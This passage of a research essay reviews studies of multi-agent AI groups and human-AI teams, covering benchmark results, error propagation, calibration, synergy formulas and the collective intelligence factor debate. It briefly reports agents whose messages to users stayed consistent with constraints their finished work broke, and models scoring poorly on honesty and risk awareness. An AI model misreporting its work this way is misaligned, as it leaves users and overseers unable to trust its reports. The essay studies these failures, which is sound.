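| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

All four kinds of group did much better than a single agent at financial analysis and much worse at planning. Decentralised groups also did slightly better than a single agent at web searches (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). On average, using a group instead of a single agent lowered the success rate by 0.3%, or by roughly 15% if financial analysis is excluded.

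The agents' logs help explain the difference. In finance, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effects on the business. A single agent had to do these tasks in turn and didn't get far with any of them. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three short steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the group used much of its budget on messages.

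Kim and colleagues also found that groups tend to do worse than a single agent if the single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because decentralised groups improved on a single agent that completed 63% of office tasks, and centralised groups did worse than one that completed only 34% of command-line tasks. The statistical model behind the threshold explains a little over a third of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. They also used only 20 problems per combination for software repair and command-line tasks, so small differences there could be luck.

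If the threshold is roughly right, it is some evidence for gradual progress, because groups add less as single agents improve. Success also rose roughly in a straight line with the ability of the underlying models. If networks improved sharply once their members were good enough, we might have expected a faster rise among the strongest models, but there was no sign of one. These groups had at most four agents, however, so the results are only weak evidence about networks of thousands.

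### How errors spread

A group can correct its members' errors or pass them on. If five programs each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote will be right 84% of the time. *Jeopardy!* suits this method because each question has one short answer, and many programs can look for evidence separately.

Long jobs are harder because later steps depend on earlier ones. If each step of a 100-step job has a 99% chance of success, and nobody catches the errors, the whole job will succeed only 37% of the time. Voting helps less if the agents are copies of the same model, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. However, Tomašev and colleagues think copies are less likely to work at cross purposes.

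Kim and colleagues report that independent groups of agents amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised groups 7.8 times, hybrid groups 5.1 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. Based on records of the agents' work, these figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers.

The failure rate rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, across the finance, web, office and planning tasks, a single agent failed 53.4% of the time and an independent group 63.0%, or 1.18 times as often. The amplification figures also didn't predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups. Checking one another's work probably helps, but this experiment doesn't show that runaway errors are the main reason groups fail.

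Another reason is that agents lose information when they communicate. A single agent keeps its whole history in one memory, while members of a group have to condense what they know into messages. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that agents' understanding of the situation overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

### A stronger agent or more agents

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, studied questions that require several facts to be linked together. They gave both sides the same number of reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text in which a model works out its answer. The single agent consistently did as well as the group or better. Their explanation uses the data processing inequality:

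$$I(A;M) \le I(A;C)$$

- $A$ is the right answer.
- $C$ is everything the first agent has read.
- $M$ is the message it writes for the next agent, using only $C$.
- $I$ is the amount of information that one thing gives about another.

A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. A single agent that makes perfect use of its material therefore gains nothing by passing on a summary. But real agents can lose track of things in long texts, and a summary may then help. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that groups become competitive with a single agent when that agent uses its material badly, or when the group gets more computing power.

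*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares two ways to spend a fixed computing budget, on making one agent stronger or on running more agents in parallel. The better choice depends on how quickly a single agent improves with more computing power. A simple vote on a yes-or-no question illustrates this. Suppose an agent's advantage over guessing is small and follows a power law, and that a group's errors are unrelated:

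$$\text{one agent: } c\,x^{\beta} \qquad\qquad n \text{ voters: about } 0.8\sqrt{n}\; c\,x^{\beta}$$

- $x$ is the computing power each agent gets.
- $\beta$ is how quickly an agent improves with more of it.
- $c$ is a constant.

If an agent is right 51% of the time, a majority vote of about a hundred such agents would be right 58% of the time. Giving all of that computing power to one agent would raise its accuracy to 54% if $\beta$ is 0.3, but to 75% if $\beta$ is 0.7. When the alternative is a large group, the single agent becomes the better choice once $\beta$ rises above a value close to 0.5. Developers might therefore switch quite suddenly from single agents to large groups, but this wouldn't by itself cause a jump in ability, because the two options are equally good at the point where they would switch.

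*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) follows a preregistered plan to extend these tests to agents that serve a user. It concludes that anyone who proposes a group of agents for such work should have to show that the group outperforms a single agent.

Groups of agents can still be worthwhile when computing power is plentiful. *Beyond big models*, the technology company Cognizant's account of its own system, reports that more than a million small agents solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with over a million steps. They checked one another's work throughout and finished without error. Without checks, an agent would need to make fewer than about 0.7 errors per million steps to have an even chance of finishing perfectly. So groups can do well at tasks with a strict order of steps if each step is easy to define and check. But Cognizant didn't compare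 the system with a single agent given equal resources, and a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle perfectly.

Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mainly let developers solve many problems sooner, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He admits he has less experimental data than he would like. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations may be a counterexample. According to the introduction to Naam's essay, people widely attribute that work to a large swarm of agents, but without a single-agent attempt on the same budget, we can't tell how much the swarm contributed.

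Each extra agent may add less ability than the last, but there may soon be far more agents. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian report on the essay, gives Genewein's more cautious estimate that the number of available agents could grow more than a thousandfold by 2030. If every tenfold increase in agents added the same amount of ability, a thousandfold increase would add that amount three times. If the number of agents also grew at a constant percentage rate, ability would rise by the same amount each year.

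## What a computer must be able to do to think as part of a group

Malone's second premise was that computers can take on more complex thinking in groups as they become more general. To judge this, we need to know what kinds of thinking a group has to do, and what skills a computer would need to do that thinking with people.

### Five mental processes

In *How Human-Computer ‘Superminds’ Are Redefining the Future of Work*, Malone lists five mental processes that an intelligent person or group needs, or at least some of them:

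- creating possible actions
- deciding which to take
- sensing what is going on in the outside world
- remembering the past
- learning from experience

His 2018 slides add a sixth, acting.

Suppose a cosmetics company is planning to launch make-up that it mixes for each customer using a selfie, a product Malone invented for an example about Procter & Gamble. Employees could propose versions in an online contest, and a prediction market could help them choose among these by estimating the sales of each one. Software could track what customers post about the brand and remind the team of ideas that worked in earlier launches.

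For learning, Malone imagines experts gradually handing over the judging of proposals to a program. At first, the experts judge every proposal themselves. The program learns to predict their verdicts and begins to suggest them. If the experts agree often enough, it starts rejecting proposals without asking. The risk is that it will reject good ideas. Malone notes that in the 1970s most people saw no future in personal computers, and a program trained to copy the usual verdict would probably have rejected them too. He suggests finding people who have spotted breakthroughs early in the past and asking them to review the rejected proposals.

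*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) divides a group's thinking into three basic functions (reasoning, memory and attention) and a process that coordinates them. The framework, co-written by Malone's collaborator Anita Woolley, covers how members keep track of one another more fully than Malone's list does. For example, a group's memory includes knowing who knows what, and its attention includes whether everybody is focusing on the same priorities. The framework is a proposal and contains no new data, but it reveals a real gap in the list of five, because a computer could be good at all five processes by itself and still not know which colleague to ask about the factory.

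### Four roles

Malone also describes four roles for a computer in a group, each leaving people with less control than the one before. The last column of this table, which is not from Malone, lists what a computer would need in an open-ended job such as the launch.

| Role | Malone's examples | What the role adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Spreadsheet | Following instructions |
| Assistant | Autocorrect, Stitch Fix's algorithms | Inferring goals and taking initiative |
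| Peer | AI Jim, a chatbot that settles simple insurance claims and passes the rest to human colleagues | Sharing context, stating confidence accurately, modelling what others know, disagreeing usefully |
| Manager | Traffic light, Foldit | Dividing work, assigning it and judging the results |

The two examples of computers as managers are very narrow machines. A traffic light does the job of a police officer directing cars, and people are used to it. Foldit helps scientists find new ways of folding protein molecules. Malone says people propose the shapes, because they are better at it, and the computer calculates the potential energy of each one. The computer therefore does one part of a manager's job, judging people's work, but can't do anything else. He says Foldit has contributed to research on treating AIDS.

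CrowdForge, another of Malone's examples, managed whole writing projects without needing to understand any of the subjects. It assigned one online worker to outline an encyclopedia article, others to find facts for each section, and others to turn the facts into paragraphs. Readers preferred the results to articles written by one person.

These machines can be managers because their designers settled the difficult questions in advance. Traffic engineers chose the goal, Foldit has a formula for judging results, and CrowdForge splits up every article in the same way. A product launch comes with no preset goal, formula for judging results or way of dividing the work.

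Role and generality are therefore separate scales. A machine's role depends on how much control it has over the work, and its generality on how many kinds of situation it can handle. A chatbot that answers questions about almost anything, but only when somebody asks, is a fairly general machine in a low role. This distinction supports Malone's case, because computers can take high roles long before they have general intelligence if somebody has simplified the setting. But it also means a machine doesn't become a good peer or manager just by becoming more general.

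### The tool: following instructions

If the launch team uses a computer as a tool, somebody tells it to shorten a slogan or add up the advertising costs, and checks the result straight away. Even simple instructions like these get harder for a modern language model to follow as their number grows.

*RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, each with three harnesses, on 101 tasks, such as analysing data or writing software, that an agent carries out by typing commands to a computer. In one version of each task, the agent got complete instructions at the start and worked alone. In the other, a scripted user gave the instructions bit by bit, corrected the agent, changed the requirements and sometimes asked for something risky.

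Agents passed 98.8% of the tests in which the user changed the requirements several times. But they passed only 54.4% of the tests of whether they still respected earlier constraints, and 29.3% of those in which instructions from different points in the conversation conflicted. If the launch team set a budget of $2 million and later asked for a second video, an agent with this weakness might make the video without considering the budget.

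The agents' messages weren't a reliable warning of failure. When an agent failed to follow a constraint, the failure nearly always showed up in its finished work. But in about half of the cases where Liu and colleagues could also check what the agent told the user, its messages had been consistent with the constraint.

### The assistant: inferring goals and taking initiative

An assistant must be able to work without constant supervision. If the team asks it to get the launch page ready, it should realise that the page needs legal approval, draft the request, and carry on with the pictures while it waits. It has to infer what people want from incomplete instructions, and ask when it can't.

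With one of the harnesses, Claude Code, agents completed 47.4% of tasks when they had full instructions and 46.8% when they had to get them from the scripted user. The averages are nearly the same, but the user's involvement turned failure into success in 17.9% of runs and success into failure in 18.5%. Liu and colleagues report that the models that did better with a user asked for clarification and used the corrections, while those that did worse tended to continue with partial information.

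Agents were fairly good at changing a plan after hitting an obstacle (80.2%), but much worse at recognising that the task had grown (51.7%). An obstacle usually produces an error message, but nothing on the screen shows that "a launch page" has become a shop in four languages.

A good assistant also recognizes which actions need permission. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero for safety and awareness of risk with two of the three harnesses, although it completed about half of its tasks. It may still have heeded some warnings, because a model gets credit for a type of situation only if it handles at least 75% of the cases perfectly. A model that handled 70% of them perfectly would get no credit for that type.

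The same caution applies to the finding that 91% of the successful runs with a user still failed at least one test of collaboration. The benchmark has about 16 checklist items per task. If all of them applied and the failures were unrelated, an agent that passed each item 86% of the time would fail at least one item in 91% of runs. Such an agent would be annoying to work with but still quite useful.

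Another measure is how often people have to step in. They did so in over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks, so agents usually still needed supervision on jobs of that length. The figure alone doesn't show whether people were rescuing the agent or answering sensible questions. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with simulated people, addresses this by measuring the rate of intervention, the quality of an agent's clarifying questions, and whether its requests for control were justified.

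### The peer: sharing what each member knows

As a peer, the computer is responsible for its own part of the launch. Suppose it handles supplies and learns that the factory can mix only 500 shades a week. It has to tell the people who need to know, say how sure it is, remember that marketing hasn't seen the factory's email, and object if the team picks a date the factory can't meet.

Researchers test how well agents share context by splitting up the information that a problem requires. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), two agents each get part of it and must exchange messages, while a single agent gets everything. The "tax" is the gap between their scores. The single agent also gets one chance to revise its answer, so that the pair doesn't benefit just from having several attempts. Revising raises the single agent's score by much less than its lead over a pair of the same model, which suggests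 that splitting the information itself lowers the score. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) found that agents with split information often exchange too little of it and combine it badly, though discussion sometimes helps them catch mistakes. All of these tests pair agents with other agents, and a person might ask better questions or might leave out something important.

People aren't very good at this either. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2023) studied 29 teams of five people who solved a problem by chat. The members struggled to use everything their teammates told them, especially when there were a lot of messages.

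A launch takes months, so a peer also has to remember things from one session to the next. This kind of memory was GPT-5's weakest point on the scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues. Searching old notes can partly make up for it. Gonzalez and colleagues expect computers to be good at storing and finding a group's past decisions, but warn that language models can present outdated information with confidence. Notes don't help much if the agent failed to write down the important part, or doesn't realise that the factory has since bought a second machine. Agents already lose track of constraints within a single session, and are unlikely to do better after a three-week gap.

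### Stating confidence accurately

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* names calibration as a condition for a team of people and machines to do better than either alone. A well-calibrated member is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

Suppose a person on the launch team is 70% sure that customers will prefer the glass jar, and the computer is 90% sure that they will prefer the tube. If both are well calibrated, their errors are unrelated and there was no reason to favour either option beforehand, we can multiply the odds:

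$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 3.9$$

Odds of 3.9 to 1 correspond to a probability of 79%, so the team should choose the tube. But suppose the computer reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right only 60% of the time. The odds then fall to about 0.64 to 1, a probability of 39%, and the team should choose the jar. The computer's answer is still useful, but only if the team knows how much to discount it.

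Current agents do poorly on the related tests by Liu and colleagues, which check whether an agent is honest about risks, its own limits and the state of the work. No combination of model and harness scored more than 50 out of 100. These tests cover more than numerical confidence, and they use the same strict scoring.

### Modelling what others know, and disagreeing

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what somebody else knows, believes or wants. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed the answers of 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a language model. They separately estimated each person's ability when working alone and when working with the model, adjusting for how hard the problems were.

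The two abilities turned out to be distinct. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), a statistical model that included both predicted the answers better than a model with only one, by about five standard errors. People with a better theory of mind did better with the AI but not by themselves. The paper also says that someone with no theory of mind would get no benefit from the AI. Its estimate of that benefit is close to zero, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a substantial gain or loss.

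Riedl and Weidmann measured only the people's theory of mind. They found that the AI's answers got better or worse as a person's attention to its perspective varied from moment to moment. This suggests that much of the effort to make the AI understand people came from the people themselves. A computer that kept track of what its colleagues knew might take over some of that effort, but the study didn't test this.

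Useful disagreement is harder to measure. In one of the situations designed by Liu and colleagues, the user asks the agent to bundle up sensitive files and makes it sound routine, and a good agent should recognise the possible leak. We can score that fairly easily, but an objection to a launch date is much harder to score because sensible colleagues may disagree about whether the objection is good. The right way to object also depends on who is listening. *CollabBench* (2026) pairs agents with partners of different personalities, and criticises earlier tests in game environments for measuring mostly efficiency and leaving out the social side of working together.

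People may not treat a computer as a peer even when it is capable of being one. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players gain if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when the other players learned they were playing with a bot. The bots were just as skilled as before, so a computer's success as a peer depends partly on how people feel about it.

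### The manager: dividing work and judging it

As the manager of the launch, the computer would split the project into jobs, give the packaging to one person and the safety tests to another, and decide whether the results were good enough. It would sometimes have to give a person a job it could do itself, because the person would do it better.

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small part of this. A model and a person each had a figure in a maze. Only one figure could move per turn, and they won as soon as either reached the target. The model decided whether to move its own figure or give the turn to the person, and it could suggest a direction when it gave up the turn. The researchers varied the starting positions so that the person's route was shorter than the model's, longer or the same length.

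Three of the four models could solve nearly every maze alone. They gave the first move to the person about 80% of the time when the person's route was shorter, and almost never otherwise. Command R, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, gave the person most of the moves regardless of whose route was shorter. So we can learn little about whether a model delegates well from how often it asks for help.

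Whenever a model let the person move first, it also suggested a direction. That made sense because the model saw the whole maze and the person saw only the part nearby. But a manager who did this with an expert would be wasting the expert's knowledge.

The experiment had only four human players, all of whom helped write the paper. The maze also makes delegation unusually simple, since the model only has to compare the lengths of two routes. On the launch, it would have to account for one designer being quick but careless and another being about to go on holiday. It would also have no equivalent of Foldit's energy formula. The nearest thing is the sales figures, which arrive after the group has made its decisions.

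### Does skill alone predict skill in a team?

Most measures of AI progress, including METR's time horizons, test what a system can do by itself. We could use them to judge Malone's second premise if a system's ability to work alone also predicted how good a teammate it would be.

The results from Liu and colleagues allow a rough check. This table averages the scores of seven of their models over the three harnesses:

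| Model | Tasks completed alone | Collaboration score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 39 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 48% | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | 43% | 36 |

Across all 11 models, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.4 to 0.5, depending on how we treat one inconsistent entry in the published results. Skill therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the differences in collaboration. With so few models, the real figure could be much higher or lower.

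How well a model collaborates apparently also depends a great deal on its harness, the software around the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed a similar share of tasks alone with Claude Code (56%) and with Terminus-2 (53%), but its collaboration score was 54 with Claude Code and 15 with Terminus-2.

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes, alone and in pairs. Models that did very well alone did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. The drop was especially severe for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. *AgentWorld* (2026) gave teams of agents long tasks. The best of the four fairly small models it tested completed 52% of the tasks, and teams that sent more messages didn't collaborate better.

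Skillprint (2026), a company that studies people through games, reported a larger gap in November. The players on each team were joined by a virtual rope and had to get through eight levels of a game. Teams of people won 84% of the time and teams of AI models 14%, although the models included some of the strongest available, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The AI teams also did worse as they grew from two members to four. Teams of two people and one AI did better when a person directed the strategy.

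There were only 25 games between people, but chance can't easily explain such a large gap, because the human win rate was probably at least 65%. It is less clear that teamwork caused the gap. The game requires careful timing and movement, which people may be better at, and Skillprint's announcement gives no results for an AI playing alone. The company also sells an alternative to ordinary benchmarks, so it has an interest in showing that those benchmarks miss something. *The Collaboration Gap* independently supports the finding that AI models do worse working together than alone, because it compared the same models in both conditions. The size of Skillprint's gap and the advantage of human leadership still need independent confirmation.

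The maze experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the two skills are related. The model that was bad at mazes was also bad at choosing when to involve the person, probably because it couldn't tell whose route was shorter. A computer has to understand a job fairly well before it can share it sensibly, but GPT-5.6 Sol's scores suggest that understanding the job isn't enough. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, similarly concludes that a team's shared understanding comes from how its members interact and not from their abilities alone.

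Newer models seem to be getting better at working both alone and in a team. Claude Opus 5 completed more tasks alone than Opus 4.8 and had a much higher collaboration score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also improved on V4 Flash in both respects, though by less. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and nobody can yet plot how well models work in a team over several years, as Epoch and METR do for how well they work alone.

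## What it means for a group to become more capable

We can judge Malone's third premise, that computers make groups more capable, by three different standards.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines two ways a group can become more capable. *Augmentation* means that people with a computer do better than the same people without it. *Synergy* means that they do better than both the people alone and the computer alone. One experiment in the review, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, found augmentation but no synergy. People were right 55% of the time by themselves and 69% of the time with an AI's advice, but the AI by itself was right 73% of the time.

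Augmentation is a sensible standard when law, ethics or safety requires a person to do the job. In other cases, Vaccaro and colleagues argue, most people who talk about the potential of human-AI groups mean synergy, because without it they could use the human or the AI alone, whichever is better.

A third standard is that the group's general ability rises, so that it gets better at a wide range of tasks. This is closest to what Malone means by a more intelligent group. A team that achieved synergy at spotting fake reviews might still be no better than before at planning a budget or settling an argument.

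### Hedges' g

Some experiments measure accuracy, others errors or the quality of an essay. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues convert each result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in terms of how much individual scores vary:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}, \qquad J \approx 1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2) - 9}$$

- $\bar{x}_1$ is the average score of the people working with the computer.
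- $\bar{x}_2$ is the average score they have to beat (the baseline).
- $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically are from the average.
- $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of participants in the two conditions.
- $J$ is a correction for small experiments, which would otherwise exaggerate the difference.

Suppose people score 75 on average with a computer and 70 without it, and the standard deviation is 10. The uncorrected difference is 0.5. The correction lowers it to 0.49 with 20 people in each condition, and to 0.45 with five in each. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means the average person with a computer does better than about 69% of people without one.

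The baseline for augmentation is the people alone. For synergy, it is the people alone or the AI alone, whichever has the higher average. One experiment can therefore have a positive g for augmentation and a negative g for synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in the averages across 106 experiments.

A large g doesn't necessarily mean a large practical benefit, because g divides the gain by the standard deviation. A five-point gain gives a g of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 10 but 0.25 if it is 20, so an experiment on very similar people can produce a larger g than one on a more varied group. Most of the experiments also measured only one thing, such as overall accuracy. In radiology a rare mistake can be extremely harmful, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth including people who catch such mistakes even if the AI alone has better average accuracy.

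### Why better machines make synergy harder

In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. We can work out when such a team beats the machine. Suppose that:

- the machine alone is right with probability $a$
- when the machine is wrong, the person corrects it with probability $c$
- when the machine is right, the person replaces its answer with a wrong one with probability $s$

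The team is right if the machine was right and the person left its answer alone, or if the machine was wrong and the person corrected it:

$$\text{team accuracy} = a(1-s) + (1-a)c$$

This is greater than $a$ only if the person rescues more answers than they spoil, so that $(1-a)c > as$. Dividing by $a$ gives the condition:

$$s < \frac{c(1-a)}{a}$$

The limit on $s$ falls quickly as the machine improves, because the person has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The table shows the limit for a person who corrects half of the machine's errors. It also shows what happens if this person always spoils 10% of the machine's right answers and would be right 60% of the time alone.

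| Machine alone | Limit on $s$ | Team accuracy if $s$ is 10% | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 74% | +14 points | +14 points |
| 80% | 12.5% | 82% | +22 points | +2 points |
| 90% | 5.6% | 86% | +26 points | −4 points |
| 99% | 0.5% | 90% | +30 points | −9 points |

The person behaves the same way in every row. As the machine improves, augmentation roughly doubles, while synergy turns into a loss.

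In the fake review experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time and the team 69%. If people corrected half of the AI's errors, the limit on $s$ was about 18%, but they must have spoiled about 24% of its right answers. We can't tell from the three accuracies whether people corrected half of the errors, but they spoiled more answers than they corrected.

People might learn to overrule a better machine less often, which would lower $s$. But a very good machine may still make errors mainly in cases that people also find hard, which would lower $c$. If a machine were right 99% of the time, a person who caught half of its errors and never spoiled a right answer would add only half a percentage point to its accuracy. That would still halve the number of errors, which could matter a lot in a hospital.

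All this assumes that the machine is more accurate than the person. If the person is more accurate, the team has to beat the person working alone to achieve synergy.

### When people and machines make the same mistakes

A person can't easily correct a mistake that they would have made themselves. Researchers measure the overlap by the error correlation, $\rho$ (rho), which is 0 if the two members' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong on the same questions. If both are right with probability $a$, the chance that at least one of them is right is:

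$$a + a(1-a)(1-\rho)$$

If two members are each right 80% of the time, the chance that at least one is right is 96% when their errors are unrelated, 88% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 83% when the correlation is 0.8. A team that only chooses between their answers can't be right more often than that, however well it chooses.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) therefore recommends combining the judgments of people and AI only when their errors are uncorrelated. Computers can also make the people in a larger group more alike, for example if five colleagues all ask the same language model for advice. Yasseri and colleagues warn that adding AI doesn't necessarily make a group more diverse.

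Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, tried to calculate how much correlation makes synergy impossible. They assume that:

- the question has two possible answers
- the person and the machine each give an answer and a level of confidence
- each one's confidence comes from a noisy signal that follows a bell curve, with a different average depending on which answer is right
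- the team's answer depends only on these two answers and confidence levels

The main theorem is that some way of combining two members' answers beats the better member if and only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. When the two are equally accurate and barely better than guessing, the threshold is about equal to their accuracy, roughly 0.5.

This simple version is unreliable for members who do much better than chance. Guo and colleagues say in a footnote that their formula is exact only near chance. For two members with 80% accuracy, it gives a threshold of 3.2, which sets no limit because a correlation can't exceed 1. In their plain-English explanation, however, they give 0.8 for the same pair. They also say there that nearly perfect members need almost no correlation, but a threshold close to the members' accuracy would rise as they improved. The published proofs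 are only sketches.

"Impossible" also seems too strong to me. The usual version of this model assumes that the noise in the two signals is jointly normal. Two equally accurate members can then always gain something by adding their signals together, unless the signals are identical. If each member is right 75% of the time, I calculate that together they can be right at most about 83% of the time with unrelated errors, 77% with an error correlation of 0.4, and 75.2% with a correlation of 0.8. Highly correlated errors therefore still allow a gain, but it may be too small to justify the effort of combining the signals.

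The data fit this weaker claim. Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 pairs of a person and an AI model that had classified the same images. The average gain was 4.2% for pairs below the threshold and 0.3% for the rest, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

Guo and colleagues exclude discussions in which the members come up with new answers. Their model also can't represent a task that the members divide, because both answer the whole question. Suppose a job has two parts and both have to be right. The machine gets the first part right 95% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and the person's rates are the reverse. Either alone completes the job correctly about 48% of the time. If each does the part they are good at, they succeed 90% of the time. If each did the whole job and their errors were unrelated, at least one would succeed only 72% of the time, so even if the better result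 were always chosen, they would do worse than by dividing the job.

The condition I derived for $s$ also doesn't apply to tasks divided between a person and an AI. Such tasks are common in real workplaces but rare in experiments. Only 3 of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance.

### A general factor for groups

To measure whether a group has become more capable in general, we need a test that covers many kinds of task. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris, Malone and colleagues (2010) borrowed the method psychologists use to find the *g* factor in individuals. They gave groups a varied set of tasks and checked whether groups that did well on one also did well on the others.

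In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. At the end, each group played draughts against a computer. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people, a wider range of tasks, and an architectural design problem as the final test.

In both studies, one factor accounted for over 40% of the variance in the groups' scores, and the next largest accounted for 20% or less. Woolley and colleagues called the first one the collective intelligence factor. A group's score on this factor correlated with its result at draughts (0.52). Its members' average intelligence correlated much more weakly with that result (0.18), and the weaker correlation could be due to chance.

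The 40% figure is less impressive than it sounds. With five tasks, a factor would account for at least 20% of the variance even if the tasks were uncorrelated. In the first study, the average correlation between tasks was 0.28, which is enough for a factor to account for about 42%. With a correlation of that size, groups' scores on one task typically account for only about 8% of the variance in their scores on another.

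The most surprising results concerned what goes with a high score:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with the factor |
|---|---|
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 |
| Most intelligent member's score | 0.19 |
| Members' average social perceptiveness | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Unequal turn-taking in conversation | −0.41 |

Social perceptiveness here means being able to tell what somebody is feeling from a photograph of their eyes. The women in the study were better at this than the men, which seemed to explain most of the effect of having more women in a group. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower scores, but Woolley and colleagues could measure this only in groups whose members wore electronic badges. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict the score.

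These correlations don't prove that better listening makes a group more intelligent. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* also reports that many people score near the maximum on the eyes test, which makes it hard to distinguish between them.

Later researchers turned the method into a standard online test. Woolley, in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, explains that it includes four types of task:

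- *Generate*: list as many ideas as possible, with more credit for rare ones.
- *Choose*: solve a problem, such as a Sudoku with several solutions, in which each member's numbers limit what the others can enter.
- *Negotiate*: play a game in which a high bid pays off only if everybody else bids high too.
- *Execute*: copy a text quickly into a shared document without typing over one another.

The factor doesn't seem to depend on meeting in person. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found that it accounted for 49% of the variance in groups that met face to face and 41% in groups that could only exchange text. This is useful for studying AI, since a language model can take part in a text chat much as a person can.

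### The dispute about the factor

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples. They found that the factor explained very little of the variance on many of the tasks, and concluded that the evidence for it was weak. They also suspected that some of the correlation between tasks came from people who weren't trying. A group that doesn't try will do badly at everything, which makes the tasks look more closely related than they are.

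Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence, and that the data didn't support their explanation in terms of members' effort and ability. They agreed that the measures needed improvement. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count effort as part of collective intelligence. In her account of the test, Woolley lists it as one of the processes that produce collective intelligence. If a group reliably gets its members to try hard, that seems to me a real ability rather than a statistical error. But it is only an ability of the group if the effort carries over to other tasks, and doesn't just reflect how bored the participants were during the test.

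*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), one of two larger reviews published that year, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together best predicted its score, followed by its members' individual skill and then by who was in the group. Malone and Woolley were co-authors.

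Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, were more sceptical. They report that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had at least partly failed. Some independent researchers found no single factor, while Bates and Gupta found one but concluded that it mostly reflected the intelligence of the individual members. According to *High-performing teams*, members' intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between Bates and Gupta's groups.

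Rowe and colleagues also looked at how well the factor predicts performance on a separate task. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.06 for members' average intelligence, but nearly all the studies they used came from Woolley's collaborators. Earlier reviews of group performance had found an average correlation of 0.28 for members' intelligence, so the factor may predict performance no better than ordinary intelligence tests do.

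Even its supporters now describe a more complicated structure. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalysed the same 22 studies and found that a hierarchy with three parts (memory, attention and reasoning) fitted the data best.

Groups probably differ somewhat in how well they do across many tasks. It is much less certain that these differences reflect a property of the group separate from its members' abilities.

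### Testing groups that include AI

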